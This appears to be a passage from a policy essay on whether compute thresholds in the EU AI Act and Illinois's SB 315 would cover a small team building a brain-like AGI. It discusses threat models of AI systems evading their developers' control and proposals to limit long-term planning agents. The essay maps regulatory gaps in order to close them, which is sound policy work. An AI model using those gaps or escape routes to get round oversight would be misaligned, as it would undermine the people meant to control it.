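Regulators could count the computation a system uses while running, but Osogami thinks this would not be enough. People can store results and reuse them, or run the same search in parallel without knowing about each other. When a system learns as it works, there is no clear line between training and use.

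Illinois's SB 315 will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It covers "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The version that the state senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a foundation model as one that is "trained on a broad data set", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A system like Cyc, whose builders entered its knowledge by hand, would arguably fail the first condition however capable it became.

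The law also defines a "large frontier developer" as one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that from January 2028 these companies must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The senate's version also requires an independent audit every year.

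### A small team with ten chips

Suppose eight researchers in Chicago find a learning method like the brain's. They rent ten H100 chips for 23 days and train a very capable general system with 2 × 10²² operations, the figure that follows from Byrnes's guess. They have no revenue. They connect the system to the internet in their office but do not release it.

Their training run would have to be 500 times larger to reach the EU's threshold and 5,000 times larger to reach the one in Illinois. On the same ten chips, those runs would take about 32 years and 317 years.

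| Duty | What triggers it | Does it reach the team? |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Putting such a model on the EU market | Only if they release it there |
| EU duties for systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, with a presumption above 10²⁵ operations | Only if they release it there and regulators act without the presumption |
| Illinois transparency report | Releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No |
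| Illinois report of a serious incident within 72 hours | An incident involving such a model | No |
| Illinois safety plan and yearly audit | Such a model, and revenue above $500 million | No |

The EU's research exceptions would protect the team as long as it kept the system in the office. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the text of 27 July 2026, in which the exceptions were still in force.

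Even a company such as OpenAI, which is already a large frontier developer because of its other models, would not have to cover the same system in its safety plan if it trained the system on ten chips. The plan has to cover only the company's frontier models. The Senate's version encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller foundation models but does not require it.

The dangers listed in the Illinois law would apply to the team's system. They include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", where the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary law would still apply if the system broke into a bank, and Byrnes thinks new liability rules might help slightly. But the threat of punishment is a weak defence against a catastrophe that would leave no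 courts to impose it.

### Tens of thousands of developers

Byrnes thinks that once somebody develops the new method, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence from scratch. In his view, it would help only marginally if governments knew where every giant data centre was and what code it ran. He also expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone releases a system of this kind, so rules that apply only from release would come too late.

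He thinks regulating the research itself would be even harder, because the people most likely to find the method run experiments on small models and publish their results openly. He doubts that governments will ever restrict this work, and recalls that when the United States imposed export controls on an algorithm, the algorithm spread anyway and the courts struck down the controls.

Byrnes also thinks that campaigns to slow AI down concentrate too much on language models, which lets researchers who hope to replace those models tell the campaigners that they are on the same side. He has seen such researchers describe their work as improving "controllability" or "robustness", and believes they are sincere but mistaken. He has no answer to the reply he imagines from the campaigners, that safety advocates warned about AGI in general for decades and hardly anybody listened until they could point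 to a product.

His pessimism about law depends mostly on his low estimate of the computation required. If the first version of the method needed a thousand times the computation of a human lifetime, as one of his critics suggested, it would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. That is above both thresholds, so the laws might cover the first developer. But the method would fall below the Illinois threshold if it became only three times more efficient, and below the EU's if it became 30 times more efficient, so later developers could escape the laws unless legislators lowered the limits.

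### Rules based on ability or planning

Legislators could drop computation as a criterion and regulate any system that can do certain dangerous things. Illinois's list of dangers could serve as a starting point, and the law would then cover the Chicago team whatever hardware it used. But the team would learn what its system could do only after building it, and if the system continued to learn, it might gain a dangerous ability months after passing its tests.

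*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell, *Science*, 2024) argues that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Cohen told Kraus that some long-term planners would be magnificent, but that nobody yet knows how to make a capable one safe.

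The definition contains nothing about networks or data. It would cover a symbolic planner that runs a company for decades, but not Monty, which plans only its next look at an object. It may fit such planners better than deep networks, because if training produced the kind of learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues describe, its developers could say they never designed it to plan. Cohen's reasoning is similarly general. When Kraus asked how anyone can study the safety of future systems without knowing what code they will use, Cohen answered that researchers can look at a system's incentives and at the beliefs it is likely to form from evidence.

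The rule's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggested listing the abilities an agent would need to escape control, then estimating the resources and training methods that could produce them. He called a computation limit crude and was unsure where to set it, mentioning powers of ten with exponents in the twenties and thirties. Osogami observes that training computation is the only specific criterion in the *Science* article. A limit based on experience with language models would not cover the Chicago team, and one low enough to do so would also cover many harmless university projects. Cohen accepts that the rule would stop some safe systems and hopes that research will reduce their number. He would exempt systems that only imitate people.

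Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row on its own. If experience shows that all sequences of up to, say, 99 actions carry very little risk, regulators could allow 100. They would need to know the agent's possible actions but not its inner workings, so the rule could apply to a neural network, a symbolic planner or AXIOM.

But experience can't cover every sequence of actions. An agent with only ten actions can combine them in a million ways over six steps, so regulators would have to judge whether a new sequence was similar enough to the ones they knew. Osogami also assumes that developers can recognise and remove any action that is harmful by itself. This is realistic when the action is moving a block, but not when it is running a program, because the program could contain thousands of steps.

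All these rules would give a government grounds to stop the Chicago team, but it would first have to find out about the project. Controls on resources would help little, because ten chips are easy to rent. A warning would more likely come from someone who worked there. The Illinois law provides for reports from employees who manage the risk of serious incidents, but it defines those incidents as involving frontier models, so it would not cover a worried member of this team.
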